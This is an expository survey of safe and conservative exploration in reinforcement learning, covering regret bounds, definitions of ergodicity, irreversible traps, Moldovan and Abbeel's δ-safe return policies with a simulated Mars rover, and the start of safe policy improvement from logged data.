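# Safe and Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: Baseline Policies, Transition Risk and Recovery

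## Why exploration can cause harm that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from the rewards that follow its choices. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to try actions and learn which ones earn more. A bad try in a computer game wastes a few seconds, but a helicopter controlled by a learning agent can crash, and flying well afterwards won't undo the damage. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error while avoiding that sort of damage. Much of the work is conservative, meaning that the agent starts from a baseline policy, a way of acting that people already trust, and departs from it only with care.

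### Basic terms

Most of this research models the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows the policy. If a task never ends, this total can be infinite, so theorists either use the average reward per step or discount future rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1.

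The agent does not know $P$ at the start, so it uses a transition model, which is an estimate of $P$ and can be wrong. Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty about $P$ that more data would remove, whereas the next toss of a fair coin stays unpredictable however much data one has. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) represents epistemic uncertainty as a set of plausible models, which are all those whose predictions lie within a margin of the best estimate. The margin is wide enough to contain the true dynamics with a stated probability, and the set shrinks as the agent collects data.

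Exploration means taking actions whose consequences the agent does not yet know well, in order to find out. The usual measure of its price is regret, the reward lost during learning compared with a reference policy, usually the optimal one. If $\rho^*$ is the optimal policy's average reward per step and $r_t$ is what the agent collects at step $t$, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\rho^* - r_t).$$

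Theorists count an algorithm as successful if its regret is sublinear, that is, if $\mathrm{Regret}(T)/T$ goes to zero. The agent may do badly for a long time, provided that the fraction of time it does badly shrinks toward zero.

Many experiments divide time into episodes. At the end of each episode, something outside the agent, such as a simulator or a technician, resets it to a start state.

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a cost signal separate from the reward. The agent maximises its expected reward $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le d$, where $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ and $d$ is a budget. Wendl and colleagues require every policy the agent runs during learning to stay within the budget, not only the final one.

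### Why standard exploration can afford its mistakes

In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner introduced UCRL2, an algorithm that illustrates the usual assumption. UCRL2 counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and uses the counts to build a set of plausible MDPs. It picks the policy that would earn the most in the most favourable of these MDPs, follows it until the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled, and then plans again. This optimistic policy earns a lot if the favourable guess is right, and if the guess is wrong, the agent corrects it using the worse-than-expected results.

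How much the corrections cost depends on the diameter of the MDP. Let $T(s' \mid \pi, s)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $s$ to $s'$ for the first time. The diameter is the expected travel time between the two states that lie furthest apart, when the agent travels by the fastest policy:

$$D = \max_{s,s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\,[T(s' \mid \pi, s)].$$

For an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Auer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 stays below a constant times $DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$. They also prove that no algorithm can beat the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$ on every MDP. The bounds depend on the diameter $D$ because an exploratory action may carry the agent into a bad part of the MDP, from which it takes about $D$ steps to return, losing about $D$ in reward. If there is no way back, $D$ is infinite and the upper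 bound gives no guarantee.

Optimism becomes a problem when mistakes cannot be undone. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes how optimistic algorithms assume that states they have never observed offer large rewards and can be reached, and so keep trying to reach them. In that paper the states are unreachable, so the agent only wastes time. The same behavior would lead an agent into an unseen state that is reachable and dangerous, such as a pit.

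Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that researchers present the agent's ability to return to earlier states as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much. Moldovan and Abbeel also gave the example of a skier who avoids descending into a valley that has no lift.

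Constrained problems can make the same assumption in how they measure safety. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) measures safety over $T$ steps by the sum of $b - g(s_t, a_t)$, where $g$ is a signal whose long-run average must reach at least $b$. Its algorithm keeps both this sum and the regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. But terms of the sum can be negative, so a surplus late in learning cancels an early shortfall. This is a reasonable way to measure a factory's average emissions, but the wrong way to measure collisions.

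### Two conditions that share the name "ergodic"

Papers that assume the agent can always find a way back usually call the MDP "ergodic", but they define the word differently. Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter use the word in the same way in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). Auer and colleagues use it only for MDPs in which every policy eventually reaches every state. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) traces the difference to the quantifiers "some" and "every". The standard term for an MDP that meets the "some policy" definition is "communicating", and one that meets the "every policy" definition is best described in full as "ergodic under every policy".

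In an MDP with two rooms joined by a door, the agent can stay in its current room or walk through the door. This MDP is communicating because the agent can get from either room to the other. It is not ergodic under every policy, because an agent that always stays put never reaches the other room.

In an MDP that is ergodic under every policy, the agent eventually recovers from any mistake, whatever it does next. If the MDP is only communicating, a way back exists, but the agent has to find it, and it may be long. A machine that wears out after one million steps may do so before it recovers if the MDP's diameter is ten million steps, even though that diameter is finite.

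Theorists often relax both conditions by allowing transient states, which the agent eventually leaves for good. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) gives both definitions. An MDP is unichain if, under every policy, the agent ends up in a single recurrent class (a set of states it keeps revisiting), possibly after passing through transient states. It is weakly communicating if, apart from states that are transient under every policy, any state can be reached from any other under some policy. Every unichain MDP is weakly communicating.

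These relaxations account poorly for danger. Suppose that every route a robot can take carries some risk, however small, of a fall into a pit with no exit and no reward. Every policy eventually ends in the pit, so the pit is the single recurrent class and the MDP is unichain. The best achievable long-run average reward is therefore zero, and a robot that jumps in immediately achieves it with zero regret. A regret bound can hold in such a world without giving the robot any reason to delay the fall.

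A third use of the word "ergodic" concerns rewards. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward process ergodic if the average over one agent's infinitely long run equals the average over infinitely many agents at one moment. In its example of a non-ergodic process, each flip of a fair coin either raises an agent's wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, while the most likely outcome shrinks by about 5% a round. Almost every agent eventually goes broke, but a few win so much that the average still grows.

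### The Heaven or Hell problem

When actions cannot be undone, no learner can guarantee that it will avoid a permanent loss, as a small example shows. The agent starts in a state with two actions and has tried neither. One action leads to a state where the agent receives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a state where it always receives 0. The agent cannot leave either state. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the example to work by Marcus Hutter from 2005. The example has since become known as "Heaven or Hell".

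At the first step, any learner chooses the first action with some probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. It cannot undo this choice, so later learning cannot help. If the first action leads to hell, expected regret after $T$ steps is $pT$. If the second does, it is $(1-p)T$. The larger of the two is at least $T/2$, so every algorithm has regret that grows linearly in at least one of these worlds. Osband and Van Roy give an average-case version, in which both worlds are equally likely and no algorithm has expected regret below $T/2$, even if the agent knows everything about the problem except which action is which.

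Caution alone does not solve the problem. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

One response is to change the measure of success. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a form of regret that takes the agent's behaviour in earlier episodes as given and compares it with the optimal policy only over the current episode. A fall into a trap then counts against the agent only in the episode where it happens. Algorithms with sublinear regret of this kind, across broad enough classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, if an agent acts at random on a fixed share of its steps, and each visit to the edge of a trap carries a probability $q$ of falling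 in, its chance of surviving $n$ visits is $(1-q)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

Asymptotic optimality, another common standard, also does not penalize an agent for falling into a trap. It requires the agent to eventually act as well as possible from its current position, and inside a trap every policy may do equally badly. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that meets this standard with probability 1 in every environment a computer could simulate. They prove that if no course of action in the true environment gives near-maximal reward forever, the agent must keep trying everything, infinitely often. As a result, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which for an advanced machine in the real world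 means a severe loss of ability in general. The theorem depends on requiring optimality in every environment a computer could simulate, so a designer who can rule out some environments in advance can build an agent that explores less.

### What methods add

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also gives an exact form to what Heaven or Hell lacks. Let $V^*_t$ be the best value still attainable at time $t$, and let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy. An environment satisfies the recoverability assumption if

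$$\sup_{\pi} \left|\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[V^*_t] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V^*_t] \,\right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Under this condition, an agent that follows the worst possible policy up to time $t$ and then switches to the best one has, in the limit, prospects as good as if it had acted well from the start. Methods for safe exploration either use outside help to ensure that something like this condition holds, or give the agent knowledge that lets it do without the condition.

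An operator can reset a robot after a mistake it cannot correct itself. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats such resets as burdensome interventions and proposes judging algorithms by how many they use as well as by their regret. Resets take almost no effort in a simulator, but on a road someone has to fetch the car, and a reset cannot undo harm to a pedestrian.

Having a trusted policy means already knowing something about the environment. In Heaven or Hell, the policy would be a third action with a modest, known reward. An agent that always took this action would be certain to avoid hell but would never find heaven. Wendl and colleagues assume a policy that stays within the cost budget under every model that is plausible before learning begins. Someone must first establish that the policy does this, using earlier data or a simulator, and any later guarantee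 is only as reliable as that work.

An agent can learn about a danger from a distance if the dynamics are regular. Wendl and colleagues assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous with a known constant, which means that a small change in state or action changes the expected next state by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Moldovan and Abbeel regard it as critical for safety that the agent can learn about actions in states it has not yet visited. An agent in Heaven or Hell cannot learn this way, because neither action resembles anything it has seen. Physical dangers can also be hard to learn about from a distance. The last firm step before a cliff edge and the first step beyond it are close together but have very different outcomes, so the constant has to be large, and the agent can then infer little from the states it has visited.

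Finally, the agent can ask a mentor who knows the environment. Kosoy and Plaut et al. both prove regret bounds for this approach. Kosoy argues that traps make some prior knowledge necessary. That knowledge exists for any task people can already do, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm.

### A delivery robot and four senses of "safe"

A delivery robot makes repeated trips from a depot. Its baseline route, which it knows well, earns 8 per trip. A shortcut it has never tried earns 10, but the robot has a 2% chance of falling into a pit each time it takes it. If it falls, that trip and every later one earn 0, because the robot cannot get out. Baumann and colleagues use a similar example, in which a robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed on each direct trip through a crowd. The direct trips earn about 89 points on average, compared with 80 by the safe route.

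No policy leads from the pit to the depot, so this MDP is not communicating. It is not weakly communicating either, because a robot that follows the baseline keeps returning to the depot forever, so the depot is not transient under every policy. The regret bounds of Auer and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues therefore do not apply.

The expected total from $n$ trips by the shortcut is $490\,(1 - 0.98^n)$. Which route is better depends on how one counts.

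| Measure | Baseline every time | Shortcut every time |
|---|---|---|
| One trip | 8 | 9.8 |
| Total of 21 trips | 168 | 169.4 |
| Total of 22 trips | 176 | 175.8 |
| Total of 100 trips | 800 | 425 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 per trip | 80 | 83.1 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.99 per trip | 800 | 328.9 |
| Long-run average per trip | 8 | 0 |

With a free reset after each trip, the shortcut is the better route, at 9.8 against 8 for the baseline. If each rescue carries a penalty of more than 90, the baseline is again better. Without resets, an ordinary discount factor of 0.9 is enough to make the shortcut optimal, even though the robot will almost surely end up in the pit.

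The robot gets little warning from experience. If it takes the shortcut 34 times, it has about an even chance of never falling, and until it falls, every reward it records is 10. Its first fall is its first evidence of the danger, and it learns nothing after that.

Whether the shortcut is safe depends on which of four definitions of safety we use. Safety can mean the ability to return to a home state with a required probability, the idea behind the δ-safe policies of Moldovan and Abbeel. The robot can still return with probability 98% after one shortcut trip and 13% after a hundred. Safety can also mean doing no worse than the baseline, which the shortcut achieves in expectation over 21 trips but not over 22. It can mean a low risk of reaching an unsafe state within a stated number of steps. That risk is 2% for one trip and about 64% for fifty. Or it can mean keeping expected cost within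 a budget, as in a CMDP. If a fall costs 1 and the budget for the robot's working life is 0.05, the robot may take the shortcut twice but not three times.

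## Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel let an exploring agent try anything, provided that it would probably be able to return to its starting state if someone called off the experiment. They want it to explore the way a novice pilot learns to fly a model helicopter. The pilot first spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts, then sets it down again. Later the pilot tries the other controls, but stays low enough that cutting the power would still end in a safe landing.

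### The definition of a δ-safe policy

The agent starts in a home state $s_0$ and does not know the transition probabilities $P$. It has a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over possible transition models, which it updates as it observes more. It follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until a recall time $T$, for instance when fuel runs low, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is δ-safe if

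$$\exists\, \pi_r \ \text{ such that } \ \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\,\Big] \ge \delta .$$

$B_{s_0}$ equals 1 if the agent reaches home after the recall and 0 otherwise. The inner expectation is therefore the probability that the agent gets home from $S_T$, its state when it is recalled. The middle expectation averages this probability over the recall time and the states that the outbound policy might have reached by then. The outer expectation averages over transition models, weighted by their probability under the agent's belief. The user chooses the safety level $\delta$.

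The phrase "there exists a return policy" is outside all three averages, so a single return policy has to work well enough across all the possible models and recall times.

Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the experiment ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, so recall comes at step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent can expect about 100 steps before recall, and with $\gamma = 0.999$ about 1,000. A fixed recall time would also work.

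If the agent can be sure of getting from any state to any other, every policy is δ-safe for every $\delta$. In most physical systems, there is a small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the machine, so requiring $\delta = 1$ is usually too strict.

An earlier workshop paper by Moldovan and Abbeel offered the ability to return as one of three definitions of safety. Their example was a crawling robot that searches an earthquake site and must not get stuck in the rubble. The second definition, for a chemical plant, set a floor on expected revenue during exploration. The third, for a helicopter, relied on experienced pilots to specify the ranges of position, speed and tilt from which it would land safely with the controls off. In the later paper, the helicopter became the main example of the ability to return.

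### Three simpler definitions that fail

A list of forbidden states and actions cannot replace return policies, because the same state or action can be safe under one policy and unsafe under another. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with a small MDP in which two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One policy then alternates between two harmless actions and is safe at a level of 0.8. The other repeats a third action until it reaches a state with no exit, which happens with probability 1.

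Forbidding the third action would not fix the problem with lists in general. The delivery robot from the previous section has a 0.98 chance of still being able to return after one shortcut trip and about a 0.96 chance after two. At $\delta = 0.97$, it may therefore take the shortcut once but not twice. A list of permitted actions cannot express this limit, because the action is the same both times.

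For a step to be safe, the agent must also have a single return policy that is likely to work without knowing which possible world it is in. Suppose the agent can step from its start state to a junction with two exits. It considers two worlds equally likely: in one, only the left exit leads home, and in the other, only the upper exit does. The agent cannot recover from a wrong choice. A return policy exists in each world, but any policy the agent picks has only a 0.5 probability of getting it home. A definition that let the return policy vary between worlds would count this step as perfectly safe, because it would assume the agent already knows which world it is in.

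The third simplification, averaging the possible transition models into one and checking safety in that, can overstate the chance of returning. Suppose an agent must climb a ledge to get home, and it believes with probability 0.8 that the ledge is low enough. If the ledge is too high, every attempt fails, so the chance of getting home is 0.8. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 independently of the last, so an agent that keeps trying gets home with probability 1. The error arises because the ledge's height is unknown but fixed, while averaging makes the outcome random at each attempt. Moldovan and Abbeel give a three-state example of the same error, and they object on these grounds to earlier methods that judged safety from the best estimate of the transition probabilities alone.

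### Why the exact problem is hard

Finding δ-safe policies is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Moldovan and Abbeel prove the hardness result by encoding 3SAT, a standard hard problem, as a question about returning home. In 3SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the clauses in a list, such as "X or Y or not Z".

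In the encoding, the agent can step freely from home to an outer state, but the way back leads through one layer of states for each clause. Each layer has three states, one for each literal in the clause, and the agent can leave a state only if its literal is true. The agent's belief treats every assignment of truth values as equally likely. The simplest outbound policy goes to the outer state and waits there. The agent then has some chance of getting home if and only if at least one assignment leaves a passable state in every layer, and such an assignment is a solution of the 3SAT problem. With $k$ variables, the chance is at least $2^{-k}$ if a solution exists and zero otherwise. Anyone who could check whether this policy is safe at level $2^{-k}$ could therefore solve 3SAT.

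This construction is difficult because the same variable can appear in many layers, so whether the agent can pass at one place is correlated with whether it can pass at another. Assuming that all places are independent would rule out the construction, but then the agent could not learn about a place before going there, as in Heaven or Hell.

### A stricter condition that a computer can check

With known transition probabilities the problem is much easier. The workshop paper had already reduced that case to a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which efficient solvers exist. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore do use the average model after all, but subtract a penalty wherever the agent is unsure of the true one. The penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

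$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\min(0,\; P_{s,a,s'} - \mathbb{E}_{\beta}[P_{s,a,s'}])\big].$$

For each possible next state $s'$, the formula looks at the models in which the transition to $s'$ is less likely than on average, and measures how far it falls short. The penalty is zero if the agent knows the transition probabilities exactly, even if the outcome is a gamble, so it covers only epistemic uncertainty. (The Moldovan and Abbeel version in the conference proceedings prints max in place of min. That would turn the penalty into a bonus, and both the algorithm and the full version of the paper have min.)

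The penalty works because it bounds an exact correction to the rewards of the average model. For any given policy, this correction makes the average model give the same expected total reward as the full belief. It multiplies each deviation $P - \mathbb{E}_\beta[P]$ by the value of the next state in that particular model. Computing those values for every model would be as hard as the original problem, but each value here is a probability of getting home, so it lies between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the agent would certainly get home from the states it reaches less often than expected, and never from those it reaches more often. Assuming this worst case everywhere gives $\sigma$. The penalised average model can therefore underestimate the chance of return but never overestimate it.

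The ledge shows how much caution this adds. If the agent believes with probability $q$ that it can climb, the penalty for an attempt is $-2q(1-q)$, which is $-0.32$ for $q = 0.8$. Let $v$ be the estimated chance of getting home from below the ledge. In the average model an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, so

$$v = 0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.2\,v - 0.32, \qquad \text{which gives } v = 0.6 .$$

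The true figure is 0.8, and the average model without a penalty gives 1. In general, the penalized estimate is $2q - 1$, so the estimated probability of failure is twice the true one. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in a grid world, where their algorithm accepts a move with a true safety of 0.8 only when $\delta \le 0.6$.

The penalties add up over a long route home. With $n$ ledges in a row, the estimate is $1 - 2n(1-q)$, whereas the true chance is $q^n$ if the heights are independent. For ten ledges with $q = 0.99$, the estimate is 0.80 and the true chance is about 0.90. For fifty, the estimate is zero, although the agent would still get home about 60% of the time. An agent that uses this method therefore has to stay close to ground it knows well.

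The algorithm applies the penalty in two steps. It begins by finding the best way home from every state. Let $p$ be the average model and $\tau$ the time at which the agent reaches home. The estimated chance of return from state $s$ is

$$v^*_s = \max_{\pi_r}\, \mathbb{E}^{p}_{s,\pi_r}\Big[B_{s_0} + \sum_{t<\tau} \sigma_{S_t,A_t}\Big].$$

This is an ordinary planning problem in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for getting home and the penalty for each uncertain step on the way.

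The algorithm can solve it before it has chosen an outbound policy, because the return policy plays no part in how much the agent learns. With $v^*$ in hand, it looks for the outbound policy that explores best:

$$\max_{\pi_o}\ \mathbb{E}^{p}_{s_0,\pi_o} \sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_{S_t,A_t} + \xi_{S_t,A_t}\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}^{p}_{s_0,\pi_o} \sum_t \gamma^t\big((1-\gamma)\,v^*_{S_t} + \gamma\,\sigma_{S_t,A_t}\big) \ge \delta .$$

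Here $r$ is the expected reward and $\xi$ is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for actions with uncertain results. The factor $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ is the probability that recall comes at step $t$, so the constraint weights the chance of return from each state by the chance that the agent is there when recalled. The last term subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about where the outbound policy leads. Any bonus-based exploration method can supply $\xi$, so the constraint can be added to most existing methods.

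The best policy for a constrained problem often chooses its actions partly at random, and following such policies sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore have the agent take the proposed action with the highest estimated safety. The agent then updates its belief and solves both problems again before the next step.

### Grid worlds and a simulated Mars rover

The first experiments use a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can move down to a neighbouring square however steep the drop, but it can climb only one level at a time. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of all its neighbours. Under its belief, unseen heights are independent and equally likely to take each of the five values. The agent explores with a variant of R-max, an algorithm that gives a bonus for insufficiently known transitions. In this variant, the bonus grows with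 the number of unseen squares a move would reveal.

In the sample grids, the unconstrained agent soon drops into a hollow and stays there, while the safe agent uncovers the whole map. In one grid, the safe agent first rules out a move to the south-east because it has found no way back. After taking another route and observing the missing heights, it allows the move. The safe agent also uncovered a larger fraction of the map overall in randomly generated grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, some of them blocked by walls.

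Moldovan and Abbeel applied the method to real Martian terrain, using a simulated rover modelled on the Mars Science Laboratory. Instructions from Earth take 16.6 minutes to arrive. The rover could travel about 20 metres in that time at top speed, so it has to make some decisions by itself. The area measures 2 km by 1 km and is divided into a 100 by 50 grid of 20-metre squares. The rover may descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Its prior belief about the terrain heights comes from a satellite map accurate to about a quarter of a metre. It can measure the ground around it much more precisely, with an error that grows with distance.

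Each simulated run lasted 15,000 steps. Success was measured by how much the rover reduced entropy, its uncertainty about the heights.

| Constraint | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| Average model without penalty, δ = 0.98 | as poor as with no constraint | 2.55 ± 0.42 |
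| None | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

Even at the strictest of these levels, the rover learned more than twice as much as without a constraint, and at 0.70 it learned eleven times as much. The unconstrained rover learned less because it drove into a crater early on, where unseen ground earns the same bonus as unseen ground elsewhere. Since it can descend much steeper slopes than it can climb, it could not get out, and it spent its remaining steps on ground it had already measured. Theorists have shown that bonus-driven exploration is efficient, but they assume a communicating MDP. On terrain where the rover can always drive back out, the constraint would prevent nothing, and the caution built into the penalty could only slow the rover down.

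Loosening the safety constraint by lowering $\delta$ from 0.98 to 0.70 lets the rover learn more, but somewhere below 0.70 the gain collapses. A user who cares only about the map would therefore still want a constraint, though a looser one than a user who cares about the rover would. At $\delta = 1$ safe exploration was impossible, because the satellite map leaves some doubt about every route.

The row for the average model shows that the ledge problem matters in practice. A rover that used the average model, without the penalty, to check whether it could return did as badly as one with no constraint, although its nominal safety level was 0.98.

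These results come from one stretch of terrain. They measure how much the rover learned but not how often it got stuck, so they do not test whether the failure rate stays below $1-\delta$. Moldovan and Abbeel describe their method as almost as efficient as planning in a known MDP, but the constrained planner took about three to seven times as long as the unconstrained one. Planning 15,000 steps at $\delta = 0.90$ comes to about 46 hours, compared with less than 7 without the constraint. They used 2012 software, and a current computer would be much faster, but the number of squares still limits any method that solves two planning problems over the whole map at every step.

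### Hard cases for the guarantee

The safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the prior belief. In the Mars experiment, the belief covers only heights, and every move within the slope limits is treated as certain to succeed. If a flat square were covered in soft sand, the algorithm would apply no penalty and would approve the move at any safety level. The penalty accounts only for uncertainty represented in the belief, so it cannot protect against a danger to which the belief assigns no probability.

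Even a correct belief leaves some ambiguity, because $\delta$ averages over two kinds of uncertainty. A safety level of 0.98 can mean that each robot taking the route has a 2% chance of being lost, or that there is a 2% chance that the route is always fatal. The two are equally bad for a single robot. But if a hundred robots share the same belief and take the same route, the first means about two losses, while the second means either no losses or the loss of the entire fleet.

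An agent can plan a disaster and still count as safe, because the formula averages over recall times. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and an agent plans to explore harmlessly for 390 steps and then jump into a pit. Recall comes before the jump with probability $1 - 0.99^{390}$, which is just over 0.98, so the plan is 0.98-safe. Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe the agent as able to return with probability $\delta$ whenever it is stopped, which is a stronger property than the formula provides.

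Replanning removes this problem, since the jump fails the test as the agent approaches it. But the published algorithm replans after every action and makes the agent's current state the new home state each time, which creates another problem when $\delta < 1$. At $\delta = 1$ this is harmless, because an agent that can surely undo each step can undo them all in turn and return to where it started. At a lower $\delta$, each new plan allows additional risk of being unable to return.

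Suppose the delivery robot's model includes the shortcut's 2% risk, and the robot makes a new plan before each trip with $\delta = 0.98$. A plan to take the shortcut now and the baseline route on every later trip is δ-safe, and it is δ-safe again before the next trip. A robot that follows only the first step of each plan therefore takes the shortcut every time. Although each plan is δ-safe, the robot's chance of still being able to return after a hundred trips is 13%, far below δ. A designer who wants to limit risk over the robot's whole working life has to keep the original home state and subtract the risks already taken from the total allowed.

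The definition also puts no limit on how long the return takes. For example, a robot might have to climb a bank twenty steps high to return. Each step up succeeds half the time, and a slip takes the robot back to the bottom. It will eventually reach the top with probability 1, so the bank counts as safe even at $\delta = 1$. But the climb takes 2,097,150 attempted steps on average, and the chance of success within the first 1,000 is about 0.05%. A battery-powered robot would need the stricter version that Moldovan and Abbeel mention, which requires return within a chosen number of steps with probability $\delta$. Their framework can handle this version.

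The return condition ignores what happens along the way, so a car that hits a pedestrian and then drives home satisfies it. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) represent irreparable harm through the reward instead of the loss of a way back. Their agent faces a series of separate situations, and in each it either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. They prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts the first time can have infinite expected regret. Because the situations are separate, the agent cannot get stuck, so the model misses failures that the return condition catches, such as a rover sitting undamaged at the bottom of a crater. Moldovan and Abbeel suggest that designers can combine the return condition with other constraints, such as a limit on the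 probability of leaving a specified safe set, and any application in which the agent can hurt someone would need such a combination.

The return condition can also forbid harmless moves. If a one-way bridge leads to a better depot, a robot that crosses it can never go home, so the crossing is unsafe by definition. Baumann and colleagues discuss a weaker requirement, that the agent can reach, from any state, the states that the optimal policy keeps revisiting. Crossing the bridge would meet this requirement. But they discuss it for planning in a known MDP, whereas an explorer does not yet know where the optimal policy leads and can only be sure of places it has been, such as home.

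### Return in recent work

Research from 2026 still uses the ability to return, mostly in a form that avoids the hard computation. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the robot knows the probabilities of its own movements and is unsure only about which places are dangerous. The robot must be able to return with probability 1 to a set of states already known to be safe, without passing through a dangerous state.

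To find the states that meet this requirement, the algorithm starts with the known safe set and a larger set of candidate states that the robot has good reason to think are not dangerous. It first accepts each candidate from which some action has a chance of reaching the safe set and no chance of leaving the candidate set. It then works outward, accepting states that have a chance of reaching those already accepted. The robot could still slip into a candidate state with no route back, so the algorithm removes every state from which the robot cannot avoid that risk, and repeats the whole test until there are no more states to remove. Wherever chance then takes the robot, it still has a route back to the safe set, and because the number of states is finite, it will eventually get there with probability 1.

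A list of states is enough here, despite Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample, which depends on the agent repeating actions that each carry a small risk. When return has to be certain, no permitted action carries such a risk, so the robot can repeat these actions without accumulating risk. The other two counterexamples do not apply either, because the robot knows its transition probabilities. However, the method excludes any state from which return is very likely but not certain. A helicopter that always has a tiny chance of mechanical failure would have no safe states.

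How long the return may take is still an open question, as it was in 2012. Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that the way back may be arbitrarily long, although its expected length is finite, so the twenty-step bank would pass their test.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses a simpler version for an agent whose movements are known and deterministic, and tests it on Martian terrain data. The algorithm adds a state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it and return from it. Both papers build on earlier methods that decide which states are dangerous using Gaussian processes, which estimate an unknown function and the uncertainty of that estimate. Other researchers have the agent learn a reset policy from experience instead of computing one from a model.

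For continuous state spaces, where a robot can be at any of infinitely many positions, Shinde and colleagues drop the return requirement because tracking the sets would take too much computation. Their robot still avoids places it estimates to be dangerous, but it may get stuck in a safe place with its task unfinished.

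## Changing a baseline policy only where the data support it

An organisation that wants a better policy often has a working system and a log of that system's past actions. Safe policy improvement is the problem of using such a log to produce a better policy without taking any new actions in the environment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives reasons for accepting that restriction. A policy may run on many devices that nobody can patch quickly, and in crop management or clinical tests it can take years to see whether a decision was good.

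Let $\pi_b$ be the baseline policy that produced the log, and let $\rho(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in the true environment. The task is to find a policy $\pi$ such that

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The margin $\zeta$ is the loss the user will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it because the logged data are misleading. "Safe" here means "not much worse than the baseline on average", which does not cover unsafe states or recovery from them.

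### How a log misleads a planner

Rare actions cause problems if we estimate every transition probability by its frequency in the log and then compute the best policy for the estimated MDP. If the baseline took an action once and it turned out well by chance, that action turns out well every time in the estimated MDP. The planner maximizes estimated value, so it tends to choose such actions. A larger log may not help much, because the baseline may take some actions so seldom that they still appear only once or twice.

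The obvious method would be safe if the log contained enough samples of every action in every state. But a sensible baseline avoids actions that look bad, so its log contains few samples of them.

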